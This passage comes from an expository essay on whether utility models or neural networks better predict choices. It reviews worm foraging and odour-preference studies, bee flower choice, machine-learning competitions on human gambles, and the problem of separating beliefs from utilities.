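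To test whether anything inside the worm corresponds to the utilities, the team recorded from a neuron called AWC, which responds when a food smell weakens and can cut a head swing short. They alternated the two foods every two seconds, using the same seven pairs of densities, and compared the size of the neuron's response with the fitted utility of the mixture that worms had chosen. The response did not correlate with this utility, with the worms' preference for the better food, or with any other measure of value the team tried. It was largest when the two foods were about equally dense, and density therefore could not help the worm tell which side was better.

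Other neurons might still encode the utilities, since worms have twelve pairs of chemical-sensing neurons in the head and the team examined only one type. But the mechanism Katzen and colleagues propose doesn't need neurons that encode utilities. In their model, some sensory neurons shorten the head's swing into the less attractive stream and others lengthen its swing into the more attractive one. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference in density, the worm meets the condition in the proof. The model still needs testing. The AWC result doesn't count against using utility as an as-if model, as timtyler did.

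It is also unclear what the worms were maximising, even though the fitted function summarises their choices. They were not maximising the total amount of food they got, which would have meant staying in the denser stream, or the amount of the better food. They weren't maximising growth either, at least on a simple estimate from the density of each food and how fast worms grow on it.

The experiment did not involve chance, because a pump in a given stream brought in a predictable amount of food. It could therefore test whether worms maximise a utility, but not whether they maximise expected utility.

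### Food that takes more effort

In a later study from the same university, *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (Millet, Faumont and colleagues, 2025), an economic model predicted choices that the researchers had not yet observed. They used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments. Worms pumped at about the same rate on filaments as on normal bacteria but stored less fat, although the two kinds of bacteria had the same nutritional content. A worm therefore seems to need more pumps to get the same meal from filaments.

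The researchers put normal bacteria in one arm of a small T-shaped maze and filaments in the other, and counted the worms in each arm after an hour. At equal densities, about 55% of the counted worms were on the normal bacteria. When the filaments were twice as dense, about 58% were on the filaments. When the filaments were 1.5 times as dense, the worms showed no clear preference.

In a simple model of effort discounting, effort multiplies the value of a reward by a factor *d* between 0 and 1. The worms were indifferent between normal food at density 1 and filaments at density 1.5, so if value is proportional to density, 1 = *d* × 1.5 and *d* is 2/3. The model predicts indifference whenever the densities are in the ratio 2 to 3. Millet and colleagues tested densities of 2 against 3 and 0.5 against 0.75, with at least 120 mazes for each, and found no detectable preference in either case.

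The prediction would be wrong if effort instead subtracted a fixed 0.5 from the value of the filaments. In that case, the worms would still be indifferent between normal food at density 1 and filaments at density 1.5, but they would prefer filaments at density 3 (worth 2.5) to normal food at density 2. However, worms barely preferred normal food even at equal densities, so a small preference in the new tests would have been easy to miss.

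The team also filmed single worms on a single patch of food. The worms left a patch of filaments sooner than a patch of normal bacteria, but returned to either just as readily. A tendency to leave when feeding goes badly could therefore produce the result in the maze without any worm comparing the two arms. Suppose a worm stays 11 minutes on average in the normal patch and 9 minutes in the filaments, and each time it leaves, it is equally likely to reach either patch next. It will spend 55% of its feeding time on the normal food.

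The data may also not require the word "effort". If a pump in filaments brings in two-thirds as much food as a pump in normal bacteria of the same density, a worm that responds only to food per pump will be indifferent between the two whenever the densities of normal bacteria and filaments are in a 2-to-3 ratio. In the terms of the earlier experiment, the filaments have a higher price. But the economic model was still useful, because the researchers could work out from its discount factor which densities to test. They could not predict from the film what would happen at other densities, because they had filmed the worms at only one.

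### A cycle among three smells

The food experiments used two goods, so a simple steering rule guarantees consistency. A worm's choices can be inconsistent in more ways when there are three or more options. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues tested every pair of 28 options (various doses of seven attractive chemicals, plus a blank), 378 comparisons in all, in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019). For each comparison, they put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with the two options at the edges, and counted how many went to each.

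The researchers also measured how strongly each smell attracted worms when the alternative was a blank. These measurements give a fixed ranking, and the worms preferred the higher-ranked smell in more than 85% of the comparisons. One number for each smell therefore predicts most of the worms' choices between two smells.

The exceptions included a cycle in which worms, at certain doses, preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The team had searched for such a case and adjusted the doses to get a clear one, but it held up when they repeated the comparisons on 14 different days. Cycles were rare. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the team could classify with confidence, 3% formed a full cycle.

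A group can show a cycle even if none of its members does. Suppose a third of the worms rank the smells, from best to worst, as trimethylthiazole, isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl. Another third rank them isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl, trimethylthiazole, and the rest rank them diacetyl, trimethylthiazole, isoamyl alcohol. Across the group, trimethylthiazole then beats isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol beats diacetyl, and diacetyl beats trimethylthiazole, each by two to one, although every worm has a consistent ranking. To test for this, Iwanir and colleagues took the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and gave them the same choice again. Worms with a fixed ranking would have chosen trimethylthiazole again, but most of them went to diacetyl.

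The cycle arises in the worms' senses. When the researchers filled the dish with a moderate amount of diacetyl vapor, worms that would normally approach trimethylthiazole moved away from it. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Both chemicals activate a pair of neurons called AWA, and worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even in clean air. Worms that lacked only the AWA receptor for diacetyl still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the air. The team's explanation is that AWA normally produces an attraction to trimethylthiazole that outweighs a weak repulsion produced by other neurons. Diacetyl acts on AWA and removes the attraction, leaving only the repulsion.

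Neural shortcuts can therefore make at least one animal's preferences intransitive, as SilasBarta claimed in the LessWrong thread. SilasBarta thought this might happen because a brain fails to consider enough options, but the worms had only two options in each dish. Their preferences were intransitive because one smell changed their response to the other.

An expected-utility modeller could keep the theory by letting the utility of a smell depend on which other smell is present. But that takes six utilities (one for each of the three smells in the presence of each of the other two) to account for three comparisons, and six such numbers would fit any result. A more interesting repair is to suppose that the mixture changes the worm's beliefs while its utility for food stays fixed. Worms approach these smells because they usually indicate food, so perhaps diacetyl lowers the worm's estimate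 of the chance that trimethylthiazole comes from something edible. To show that this explains the result and doesn't just redescribe it, the modeller would need evidence that the mixture is a worse sign of food, or that the worm treats it as one.

### Whether the inconsistency is predictable

SilasBarta also claimed that neural shortcuts skew an animal's actions in ways that a network model can predict. The cycle alone doesn't show this, because the researchers found it by searching and explained it afterwards. But Iwanir and colleagues had found that trimethylthiazole reduced worms' attraction to isoamyl alcohol but not to diacetyl. The explanation therefore led to the prediction that trimethylthiazole should shift worms' choice between isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl towards diacetyl, even if few worms choose trimethylthiazole itself.

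The experiment confirmed this. When the third option was a blank, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, the ratio reversed, and only about 10% of worms chose trimethylthiazole. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a preference between two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available. (Despite its name, this condition differs from the Independence axiom for gambles.) If each smell had a fixed utility, adding the third smell could not have reversed the preference between the other two.

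In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (2019), Cohen, Teichman and colleagues looked for a general rule about when this happens. They gave worms a choice between a preferred smell and a less preferred one, then added a third. In most cases the third smell made no difference. It shifted the preference when it acted on a neuron that detects the preferred smell but not on those that detect the other one. For example, worms detect benzaldehyde with their two AWC neurons and pyrazine with their AWA neurons. Butanone, which acts on only one of the AWC neurons, weakened the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine. With some sets of smells, the preference reversed.

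To explain this, Cohen and colleagues proposed a model based on normalisation, in which a neuron's response to one smell is divided by a total that includes the other smells acting on the same neuron. The value of a smell is a weighted sum of the responses to it across neurons. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a smell of strength *s* produces a response of *s*/(1 + *s* + *c*), where *c* is the strength of any third smell acting on that neuron. Two neurons detect the preferred smell, at strength 4, and other neurons detect its rival, at strength 2. With no third smell, the response to the preferred smell is 4/5 = 0.8 in both of its neurons, and the response to the rival is 2/3, or about 0.67. If a third smell of strength 5 acts on just one of the first two neurons, the response there falls to 4/10 = 0.4. The average for the preferred smell then falls to 0.6, so the rival has the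 higher value.

If four neurons detect the preferred smell and the third smell acts on only one of them, the average falls only to 0.7, and the preference remains. The experiments followed a similar pattern. When worms detected the preferred smell with all four AWC and AWA neurons, the researchers found no consistent shifts in preference. But in mutant worms whose two AWC neurons both detect butanone, butanone affected half of those four neurons, and the preference shifted.

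All the shifts so far had involved the same AWC neuron. The model also predicted that a chemical acting only on the other AWC neuron would slightly weaken the preference for isoamyl alcohol over pyrazine. Cohen and colleagues tested this and found a shift, although it was statistically clear at only the highest of five concentrations. They had not fitted the model's numbers to their data, so the model predicted that a shift would occur but not how large it would be. They also had to assume that one AWC neuron counts for more than the other for benzaldehyde, partly to explain why some earlier combinations had produced no shift.

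So SilasBarta was right that some of the worm's inconsistencies are predictable from its neurons, and that a model with a fixed utility for each smell misses them. But they are a small part of its behaviour. A fixed ranking correctly predicts most pairwise choices, and researchers can construct it without knowing about neurons. The normalisation model also keeps part of the utility description, because it gives each smell a value and predicts that worms will favour the smell with the higher one. Its rule for how those values change with the other smells on offer is based on the nervous system. Cohen and colleagues tested whether a third smell leads worms to violate the consistency condition, but they did not compare their model with a utility model that allowed for such changes and had the same number of free parameters.

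One attempt to explain the shifts by beliefs failed. The idea was that benzaldehyde and butanone together may be a sign of something harmful in the wild, so it would make sense for worms to avoid the combination. Cohen and colleagues tested this by putting both chemicals in the same spot. The mixture attracted more worms than benzaldehyde alone, about as many as expected from adding the two attractions. The worms evidently did not treat the combination as a bad sign, so interference between the two smells is the better explanation in this case.

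### Bees and variable flowers

Testing expected utility requires uncertain outcomes, which bees face whenever they visit a flower, since some flowers are full of nectar and others are empty. *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia* summarises an experiment by the ecologist Leslie Real, in which bees chose between blue and yellow flowers. Both colours yielded the same amount of nectar on average, but the bees preferred the colour in which the amount varied less.

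The usual expected-utility explanation is that the bee's utility function is concave, so each extra drop of nectar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose every steady flower holds 2 drops, while variable flowers hold either 4 drops or none, with equal probability. If the utility of nectar is the square root of the number of drops, a steady flower has utility √2, or about 1.41. A variable flower has expected utility 0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √0 = 1. The bee therefore prefers steady flowers, although both kinds hold 2 drops on average.

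Learning is another possible explanation. According to *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia*, Montague and colleagues reproduced the bees' preference with a general model of predictive learning. The paper also reproduces it with its own model, which gives the brain chemicals serotonin and dopamine separate roles. But the paper uses a search procedure to choose the model's parameters for each experiment, so the match shows only that the model can behave this way.

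Learning can lead to the same preference without a concave utility, even in a very small network. Suppose the network has one input for each colour, and each input has a weight. The bee visits whichever colour has the higher weight, and after each visit that weight moves halfway towards the number of drops the bee found. Suppose both weights start at 2, the true average, and the bee happens to try a variable flower first. If the flower is empty, the weight for that colour drops to 1 and the bee switches to steady flowers. These always hold 2 drops, so their weight stays at 2 and the bee never goes back. If the first variable flower is full, its 4 drops raise the weight to 3 and the bee stays with that colour. But the weight can never reach 4, so the first empty flower will halve it to less than 2, and the bee will switch permanently to steady flowers.

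This bee values every drop equally. It avoids variable flowers because bad luck makes it stop visiting them, and it then cannot discover that its luck was unusual. A less extreme bee, which sometimes tried the other colour at random, would eventually go back, but bad luck would still keep it away for longer than good luck kept it there.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by controlling which flowers the bees visit. In a training period, each bee would get access to one colour at a time and make many visits to both, so that it couldn't abandon the variable flowers after an empty one. The experimenter would then let the bee choose freely and count only its first choice, because after that an empty flower could again lead it to stop sampling that colour.

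Under these conditions, the small network predicts that half of the bees will choose the variable colour. Full and empty flowers are equally common, so the weight is as likely to be above 2 as below it after training, however fast the bee learns. If the bees have a concave utility, fewer than half should choose the variable colour. With the square-root utility and weights that move halfway towards the utility of each flower, about 29% should choose it.

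The experiment would show whether the bee's response to nectar is concave, but it would not decide between expected-utility models and network models in general. A network can also have a concave utility if its input responds to the square root of the nectar. An expected-utility model can learn as the network does, by updating its estimate of the chance that a variable flower is full, just as the dog updated its estimate of the chance of pain. With the square-root utility and the same halfway steps, a bee that learns this way also has a 29% chance of choosing the variable colour.

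## Which kind of model predicts new choices better

A modeller can tune either kind of model to reproduce the bees' preference for steady flowers, so a good match after tuning is weak evidence that a model will predict new choices well. SilasBarta claimed that networks are more accurate, and timtyler doubted it. To find out, we have to fit both kinds of model to some choices and count their mistakes on choices not used in the fitting.

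### Old choices and new ones

A model can predict recorded choices well and new choices badly. Suppose a dog barks at nine in ten of the strangers who come within five metres and at one in ten of those who stay further away, and nobody knows what causes the exceptions. One model has a single free number, the distance at which barking starts. Set at five metres, it is wrong about one stranger in ten, recorded or new. Another model finds the recorded stranger who stood at the most similar distance and predicts that the dog will do the same. It makes no mistakes about recorded strangers. For a new stranger, it is wrong whenever exactly one of the two strangers is an exception. Except close to the five-metre line, that happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

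The second model overfits: it treats accidents in the data as patterns that will recur. A network with a hidden unit for every entry can do the same. More data helps, because a flexible model can then average over many strangers at each distance instead of relying on one. A rigid model can miss patterns that do recur, even with more data. If the dog never barks at people who carry food, the one-number model will keep getting those people wrong however many entries the notebook has. Statisticians call the balance between these two risks the bias-variance trade-off.

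### Why the evidence comes from gambles

The largest direct comparisons use people's choices between gambles, such as $10 for certain or an even chance of $25. The experimenter usually states every payoff and probability, so the modeller can treat the stated probabilities as the person's beliefs and fit only the utilities. A computer can also generate thousands of different problems.

This convenience limits what the results show about simpler agents. A dog has to learn the probability of a jab from experience, so a model of the dog also needs a learning rule. *Logit neural-network utility* (Hsieh, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. The model that best predicts answers to written gambles may therefore not be the best model of an animal. The networks in these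 studies also don't imitate brains. Their inputs are payoffs and probabilities, so if they predicted better, that would support SilasBarta's conclusion but not the argument from neural shortcuts. But flexibility affects prediction for statistical reasons, and there is no reason to expect its effect to be different for dogs.

People disagree about most gambles, so the models predict what share of people will choose each one. For an expected-utility model, the usual formula is

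P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−η(EU(A) − EU(B))</sup>)

where η is a number for how reliably people choose the better gamble. If η is 1 and A is better by 1, the model predicts that 73% will choose A. If 63% actually do, the error is 0.10 and its square is 0.01. The average of these squares over all the test problems is the mean squared error, which most of the studies use as their score.

### From ninety gambles to ten thousand

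The early contests gave entrants little data. In a 2015 competition described by Ho and Griffiths (2021) in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, entrants got people's choices for 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict their choices for others. Models built by psychologists and economists mostly beat off-the-shelf machine learning, and the best of them combined several heuristics from the psychological literature. In a later competition, with 210 pairs to learn from, fairly generic learning methods did better. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* that a shortage of data made it unclear how much machine learning could improve on existing theories.

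To remove the shortage, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, 2021) collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier set. They fitted each model to some or all of about 9,000 pairs and measured its error on about 1,000 others.

The expected-utility model used a small neural network to convert each payoff in a gamble into a utility. It then multiplied each utility by the payoff's probability and added up the results. Training adjusted the network's weights until the predicted choice shares were close to the real ones, so the shape of the utility function came from the data. This made the test fairer to expected utility, because a poor result couldn't be blamed on an economist choosing the wrong curve. On 81.4% of unseen problems, the model favoured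 the gamble that most people chose.

The team then removed one assumption after another. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, replaces the stated probabilities with subjective weights. With a learned curve for those weights, accuracy rose to 82.3%. A network that could learn any way of valuing each gamble, without having to multiply and add, reduced the squared error by more than prospect theory had. The largest improvement came from an unconstrained network that received both gambles at once and reached 84.8% accuracy. In that network the value of one gamble can depend on the other, much as one smell changed the worms' response to another.

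The free network predicted better than the expected-utility model by 3.4 percentage points on this measure, though the expected-utility model still picked the popular gamble in about four problems out of five. The result also depended on having data from thousands of problems. With about as much data as earlier studies had, models designed by researchers tended to predict better than the learned ones. The learned utility function needed about a quarter of the data, somewhat over 2,000 problems, to predict better than the curves economists had proposed. More flexible models needed more data but eventually predicted better. The winner of the 2015 competition led when data were scarce but fell behind the free network when data were plentiful.

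### More free numbers than choices

Hsieh and colleagues tried to get the benefits of a neural network from a small data set. They took problems from a 2018 prediction competition and excluded those their theory didn't cover, which left 169 for training and 45 for testing. The table gives the mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Model | Error on training problems | Error on new problems |
|---|---|---|
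| Expected utility, a separate utility for every prize | 1.07 | 19.47 |
| Expected utility, a curve with two free numbers | 2.28 | 1.98 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.26 | 1.98 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 1.88 | 1.74 |
| Same network with more hidden layers | 1.68 | 2.03 |

(Cumulative prospect theory is a later version of prospect theory. The training problems include some designed to provoke known departures from expected utility, which probably explains why most errors there are higher than on the new problems.)

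The worst overfitting in the table comes from an expected-utility model. When Hsieh and colleagues let every prize have its own utility, the model fitted the training problems best, but its error on new problems was about ten times that of the two-number curve. Leaving out test problems with prizes that weren't in the training problems reduced the error only to 17.82. An expected-utility model resists overfitting when its utility function has a simple shape, but the theory doesn't require one.

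The successful network gets its structure from economics too. One unit in its first layer calculates an ordinary expected utility from the two-number curve. Others respond only when a prize is almost certain. With a threshold of 0.95, such a unit outputs 0.05 for a sure prize and 0 for a prize with a 90% chance, which helps the network make the Allais choices. Another 20 units compare prizes with a reference point, so the network can treat losses differently from gains. A second layer of 15 units combines the results.

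We can say what each first-layer unit does, but the network's design implies roughly 440 free parameters, more than twice the number of training problems. It can still predict well because the units can respond only in certain ways and the training method penalises large weights. The number of free parameters is therefore a poor guide to how badly a larger model will overfit, though it is a reasonable way to compare two models of a barking dog.

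The network has a modest advantage, typically missing the true share by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the two-number curve. Hsieh and colleagues compared nine groups of network designs, and only two beat the curve on the new problems, so the best result may be partly luck. But all nine network sizes they tried in the best group beat the curve, although on the same 45 problems.

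The gain seems to come from gambles that mix possible wins with possible losses. On the 25 test problems of this kind, the network's error was 1.16 and the curve's was 2.24. This comparison favors the network, because its results come from whichever of its 15 training runs had the lowest test error. Even that run did hardly better than the curve on the other 20 problems, where the reported averages imply errors of about 1.6 for the network and 1.7 for the curve.

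### New people and new gambles

In these tests, the new problems resembled the old ones. A harder test is to fit a model in one setting and use it in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), using data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. Each person had said how much guaranteed money was worth as much to them as a gamble with two possible prizes.

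The team compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, which sort gambles by yes-or-no questions. Kernel regression bases its predictions mostly on the answers to similar gambles. These methods are not neural networks, but like a free network, they have no built-in theory of choice.

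Within a single group, the flexible methods predicted held-out answers better than either economic model in 38 of the 44 cases. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict the answers of another. They divided each model's error on the second group by the lowest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to that group directly. Leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end, this ratio started at 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but it rose to only 2.62 for prospect theory, compared with 6.42 for the forest.

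The flexible methods predicted the choices of new people about as well as the economic models did, but they predicted poorly when the gambles changed. Thirty of the groups came from a single international study and had answered almost exactly the same 27 gambles. In a repeat of the test on those groups alone, the two kinds of model had nearly identical errors. The flexible methods' poor predictions therefore can't be explained by their having learned the peculiarities of one group of people.

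Andrews and colleagues explain this with an example, given here with slightly different figures. Suppose the only training gamble is an even chance of $10 or nothing, and people say it is worth $2.50. A square-root utility function fits exactly, since half of √10 is the square root of 2.5. A decision tree that predicts $2.50 for every gamble also fits. For a new gamble that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, the square-root model predicts a value of (0.1 × √20 + 0.9 × √10)², or about $10.85. The tree still predicts $2.50, although the gamble can't pay less than $10.

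The real data showed the same pattern. In three groups, the training gambles all had the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities, so they gave the models no information about how prizes affect choices. For models fitted to these groups, the random forest's error in other groups averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For models fitted to the remaining groups, it averaged about 1.4 times. The gap also narrowed when the team fitted the models to three groups at a time.

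A formula can carry over in this way only if its structure is roughly right. The square-root model assumes that people judge the second gamble by the same rule as the first. If they used an entirely different rule for gambles that can't leave them with nothing, the formula could be far off too.

A large number of answers doesn't make up for a small number of gambles. Nagata (2025), in *On the Comparative Performance of Machine Learning and Economic Models*, analysed over 80,000 answers from 2,939 students in 30 countries to 28 gambles. Cumulative prospect theory had a mean squared error of 15.87 and a free neural network 15.81. Three methods based on decision trees all scored 14.81. They probably tied because each had learned the average answer to each gamble, which is the best any method can do if it knows the gamble but not the person. Nagata tested the models on a random fifth of the data,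 so the test gambles were mostly or entirely ones in the training data. Knowing the 28 averages is enough to predict another student's answers to those gambles, but doesn't provide a way to predict answers to a new one.

### Networks that learn a utility function

The model that Peterson and colleagues trained is both an expected-utility model and a neural network, the two kinds that the LessWrong commenters were arguing about. It calculates expected utilities with a network of weighted units, in which some of the connections are fixed to the stated probabilities. The barking dog was a smaller example, in which one weight stood for the expected utility of a bark.

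Hybrids like this one let a modeller keep the parts of a theory that seem secure and learn the rest from data. Nagata trained a version of prospect theory in which networks learned both the utility function and the probability weights. Its error was 15.62, slightly lower than that of either the usual formula or the free network. The learned utility function was almost two straight lines, with losses counting about twice as much as gains. Economists already used a curve of this shape, though the network could have learned a more complicated one.

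Peterson and colleagues also looked at where the classic theories did worst compared with their free network. One such case was a pair in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. This is probably because the usual formula depends only on the difference in value between the gambles. If η is 0.2 and one gamble is better by 1, the formula predicts that just 55% of people will choose it, even if it is obviously better.

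The team therefore built a model with two utility functions and two sets of probability weights. For each problem, one network uses both gambles to set the blend of the two utility functions, and another does the same for the weights. If one function counts a loss of $10 as −10 and the other as −20, an equal blend counts it as −15. When one gamble is plainly better, the model instead predicts a fixed share. It reached 84.2%, close to the free network's 84.8%, and needed less data. After it was adjusted to individual participants, it also predicted each participant's decisions a little better than a standard version of prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

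This model is no longer strictly an expected-utility model, because the utility of a payoff can depend on the other gamble. Unlike a wrapper, it can still predict choices between gambles outside its training data, because its two networks can only blend four fixed curves.

Researchers who study how people travel have developed hybrids of other kinds. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, calculate one utility for each option from a standard theory and another from a network, and combine them:

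utility = (1 − δ) × (theory's utility) + δ × (network's utility)

If the theory gives a bus journey a utility of 2, the network gives it 4 and δ is 0.1, the combined utility is 2.2. A small δ limits overfitting because the network can make only small corrections to the theory, while a large δ lets it make up for a theory that is too simple. With some exceptions, these hybrids predicted better than the theories alone and modestly better than the networks alone.

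Wang and colleagues also point out that the last step of nearly every network that chooses among options uses the same kind of formula as the one for P(A) above, so the numbers that enter this step can be read as utilities. In an ordinary network, however, the "utility" of the bus may depend on the train fare, so calling it a utility guarantees little about how it behaves. The simplest version of the network in *RUM-NN* (Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow, 2025) prevents this by connecting each option's utility only to that option's own features. With standard assumptions about the random part of choice, the network performed like the usual economic model of travel choices. When those assumptions were relaxed, it predicted Swiss and London journeys better.

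A network can also help improve a theory without becoming part of it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a flexible model to find flaws in a readable one. Ho and Griffiths describe how the method was applied to more than 10 million answers to questions about which pedestrians a driverless car should hit. The researchers kept revising the readable model until it predicted about as well as the flexible one, which made explicit the features that the flexible model had learned.

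### When each kind predicts better

With data on a few dozen or a few hundred different situations, a utility model with a simple curve is usually the safer choice. An unconstrained neural network needs thousands of situations to show a clear advantage, unless the modeller builds in a good deal of theory. This threshold varies, and generic learners did well in one competition with only 210 problems. The variety of situations matters most, which is why Nagata's 80,000 answers weren't enough to train a model to predict choices between new gambles.

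A free network's advantage also depends on the new choices resembling the old ones. It can predict another group's answers to familiar gambles about as well as a theory can, but a formula with roughly the right structure is more reliable when the payoffs or probabilities fall outside the range of the training data.

Which model predicts better also depends on how complex the behaviour is. A formula with two free parameters described how worms divided their pumps between two foods, so a larger network would have had little left to learn. But a model that gave each smell a fixed utility could not have predicted the reversals that a third smell caused, however much data it had, whereas a network that received all three smells as inputs could in principle learn them.

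SilasBarta's claim therefore holds for people who choose between thousands of similar gambles, but timtyler was right to reject it as a general rule. The dog's forty encounters at the gate are closer in number to the 90 problems of the first competition than to the 9,831 of the later study, so a modeller would predict the dog's choices better with one of the four-number models, in either notation, than with a large network.

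## Whether beliefs can be separated from utilities

A modeller has to work out both what a dog expects and what it wants from the same record of barks and silences, because experimenters can't tell a dog the probabilities as they do with people who choose between gambles.

In the comments on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, timtyler said one advantage of a utility model is that it "abstracts those beliefs away". The model must still include beliefs, because calculating expected utility requires probabilities, but it can store them separately from the utilities, so that either can change without the other.

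If the dog moves to a house where nobody owns a poker, the modeller can keep the utility of −10 in the expected-utility model and change only the probability. A network with a single weight of −4 doesn't allow this, because the weight combines what the dog expects with how much it minds.

timtyler proposed distinguishing utilities from beliefs by treating utilities as the part of an agent that stays fixed. Richard_Kennaway replied that no part of any biological agent is fixed. A dog that has just eaten, for instance, cares less about its next meal. Another commenter pointed out that in expected-utility theory the agent's starting probabilities are fixed too, and only its information changes. In the barking dog example, the initial 2% chance of pain is as fixed as the utility of −10. Observing what changes over time therefore isn't enough to separate beliefs from utilities.

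### What choices reveal

One commenter showed that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same choice. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana because it likes bananas twice as much as apples. It would also be indifferent if it thought the chance was 20% and liked bananas five times as much as apples, since 0.5 × 2 and 0.2 × 5 both equal 1. The commenter added that this change might cause inconsistencies elsewhere, and it does if a banana has the same utility in every choice. An agent that likes bananas five times as much as apples would give up three apples for a certain banana, but the original agent would not.

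The inconsistencies disappear if the utility of a fruit can depend on the state of the world in which the agent gets it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the banana arrives. The table gives two descriptions of the same agent. In both, getting nothing has a utility of 0.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First description:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of an apple | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of a banana | 2 | 2 |
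| **Second description:** probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Utility of an apple | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Utility of a banana | 5 | 1.25 |

Under the second description, a banana on heads is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. A guaranteed apple is worth 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, and a guaranteed banana is worth 2. The first description gives the same values for these and for every other combination of fruits.

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, states the general rule. If an agent gives state *i* the probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, one can replace it with any other positive probability *q*<sub>i</sub> if one also multiplies all the utilities in that state by *p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>. The products of probability and utility stay the same, and so do the agent's choices. One could even describe every agent of this kind as believing that all states are equally likely, and put all the differences between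 agents into their utilities.

Baccelli challenges the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices between acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state, such as a banana on heads and nothing on tails. Two of Savage's axioms are meant to stop utilities from varying with the state. One requires an agent that prefers a banana to an apple to do so in every state it takes into account. The other requires an agent that would rather bet on heads than on tails for a banana to prefer heads for an apple too. The agent in the table satisfies both axioms under either description, because the axioms concern its choices and the two descriptions produce the same choices.

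Savage gets a unique set of probabilities by also assuming that each consequence has the same utility in every state. This rules out a banana worth 5 on heads and 1.25 on tails, leaving only the 50% probability of heads. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the assumption is a convention that no observed choice could refute. It seems harmless for fruit and coins but would be wrong for an umbrella, which is worth more if it rains.

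Baccelli also finds that these changes affect utilities less than beliefs. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't alter their order, or which differences between them are larger. In the table, a banana is worth twice as much as an apple wherever the two can be compared. We can therefore learn a good deal about what an agent wants from its choices, even when we can learn little about what it expects.

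That should have pleased timtyler, but it doesn't help much with the dog. Suppose a bark has a utility of −9 in the state where the stranger at the gate has a poker, and 1 in the state where he doesn't. If each state has a probability of 0.5, barking has an expected utility of −4. If we raise the probability of the poker to 0.9, the rule changes the utilities to −5 and 5, and the expected utility is still 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4. A dog with the first pair of utilities would need nine peaceful barks to make up for a painful one, while a dog with the second pair would need only one. These ratios compare utilities in different states, and the dog's choices don't determine that comparison.

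### Mixing probability with utility

Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every possible act, including strange ones. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a less demanding theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought that an agent shouldn't have to imagine gambles that could never take place, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions, roughly by how welcome they would be as news. The utility of "A or B", when A and B can't both be true, is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

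The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved how much freedom this leaves. If P and U represent an agent's ranking, so do

P′ = P(*c*U + *d*) and U′ = (*a*U + *b*) / (*c*U + *d*)

under three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is above 0, which keeps U′ rising whenever U rises, so the ranking is never reversed.
- *c*U + *d* is above 0 for every proposition, so no probability becomes negative.
- *c* times the agent's overall expected utility, plus *d*, equals 1, so the new probabilities still add up to 1.

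Suppose somebody thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and assigns them utilities of 1 and 3. Then P = (0.5, 0.5), U = (1, 3) and the expected utility is 2. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.5. The first condition holds because *ad* − *bc* is 0.5, and the third because 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1. The multiplier *c*U + *d* is 0.75 for rain and 1.25 for sunshine, so P′ = (0.375, 0.625) and U′ = (1.33, 2.4).

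The original person would welcome a forecast of sunshine most and a forecast of rain least, with no forecast in between, at 2. The transformed person ranks them the same way, with utilities of 2.4 for a forecast of sunshine, 1.33 for a forecast of rain and 0.375 × 1.33 + 0.625 × 2.4 = 2 for no forecast. This person is more confident of sunshine than the original person and likes it less. When sunshine and rain are divided into more detailed possibilities, the second condition also matters. With these values of *c* and *d*, the condition fails if any possibility has a utility of −2 or below. If an agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be 0 to meet the condition, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Broome notes that this is the only case in which Jeffrey's theory fixes beliefs completely.

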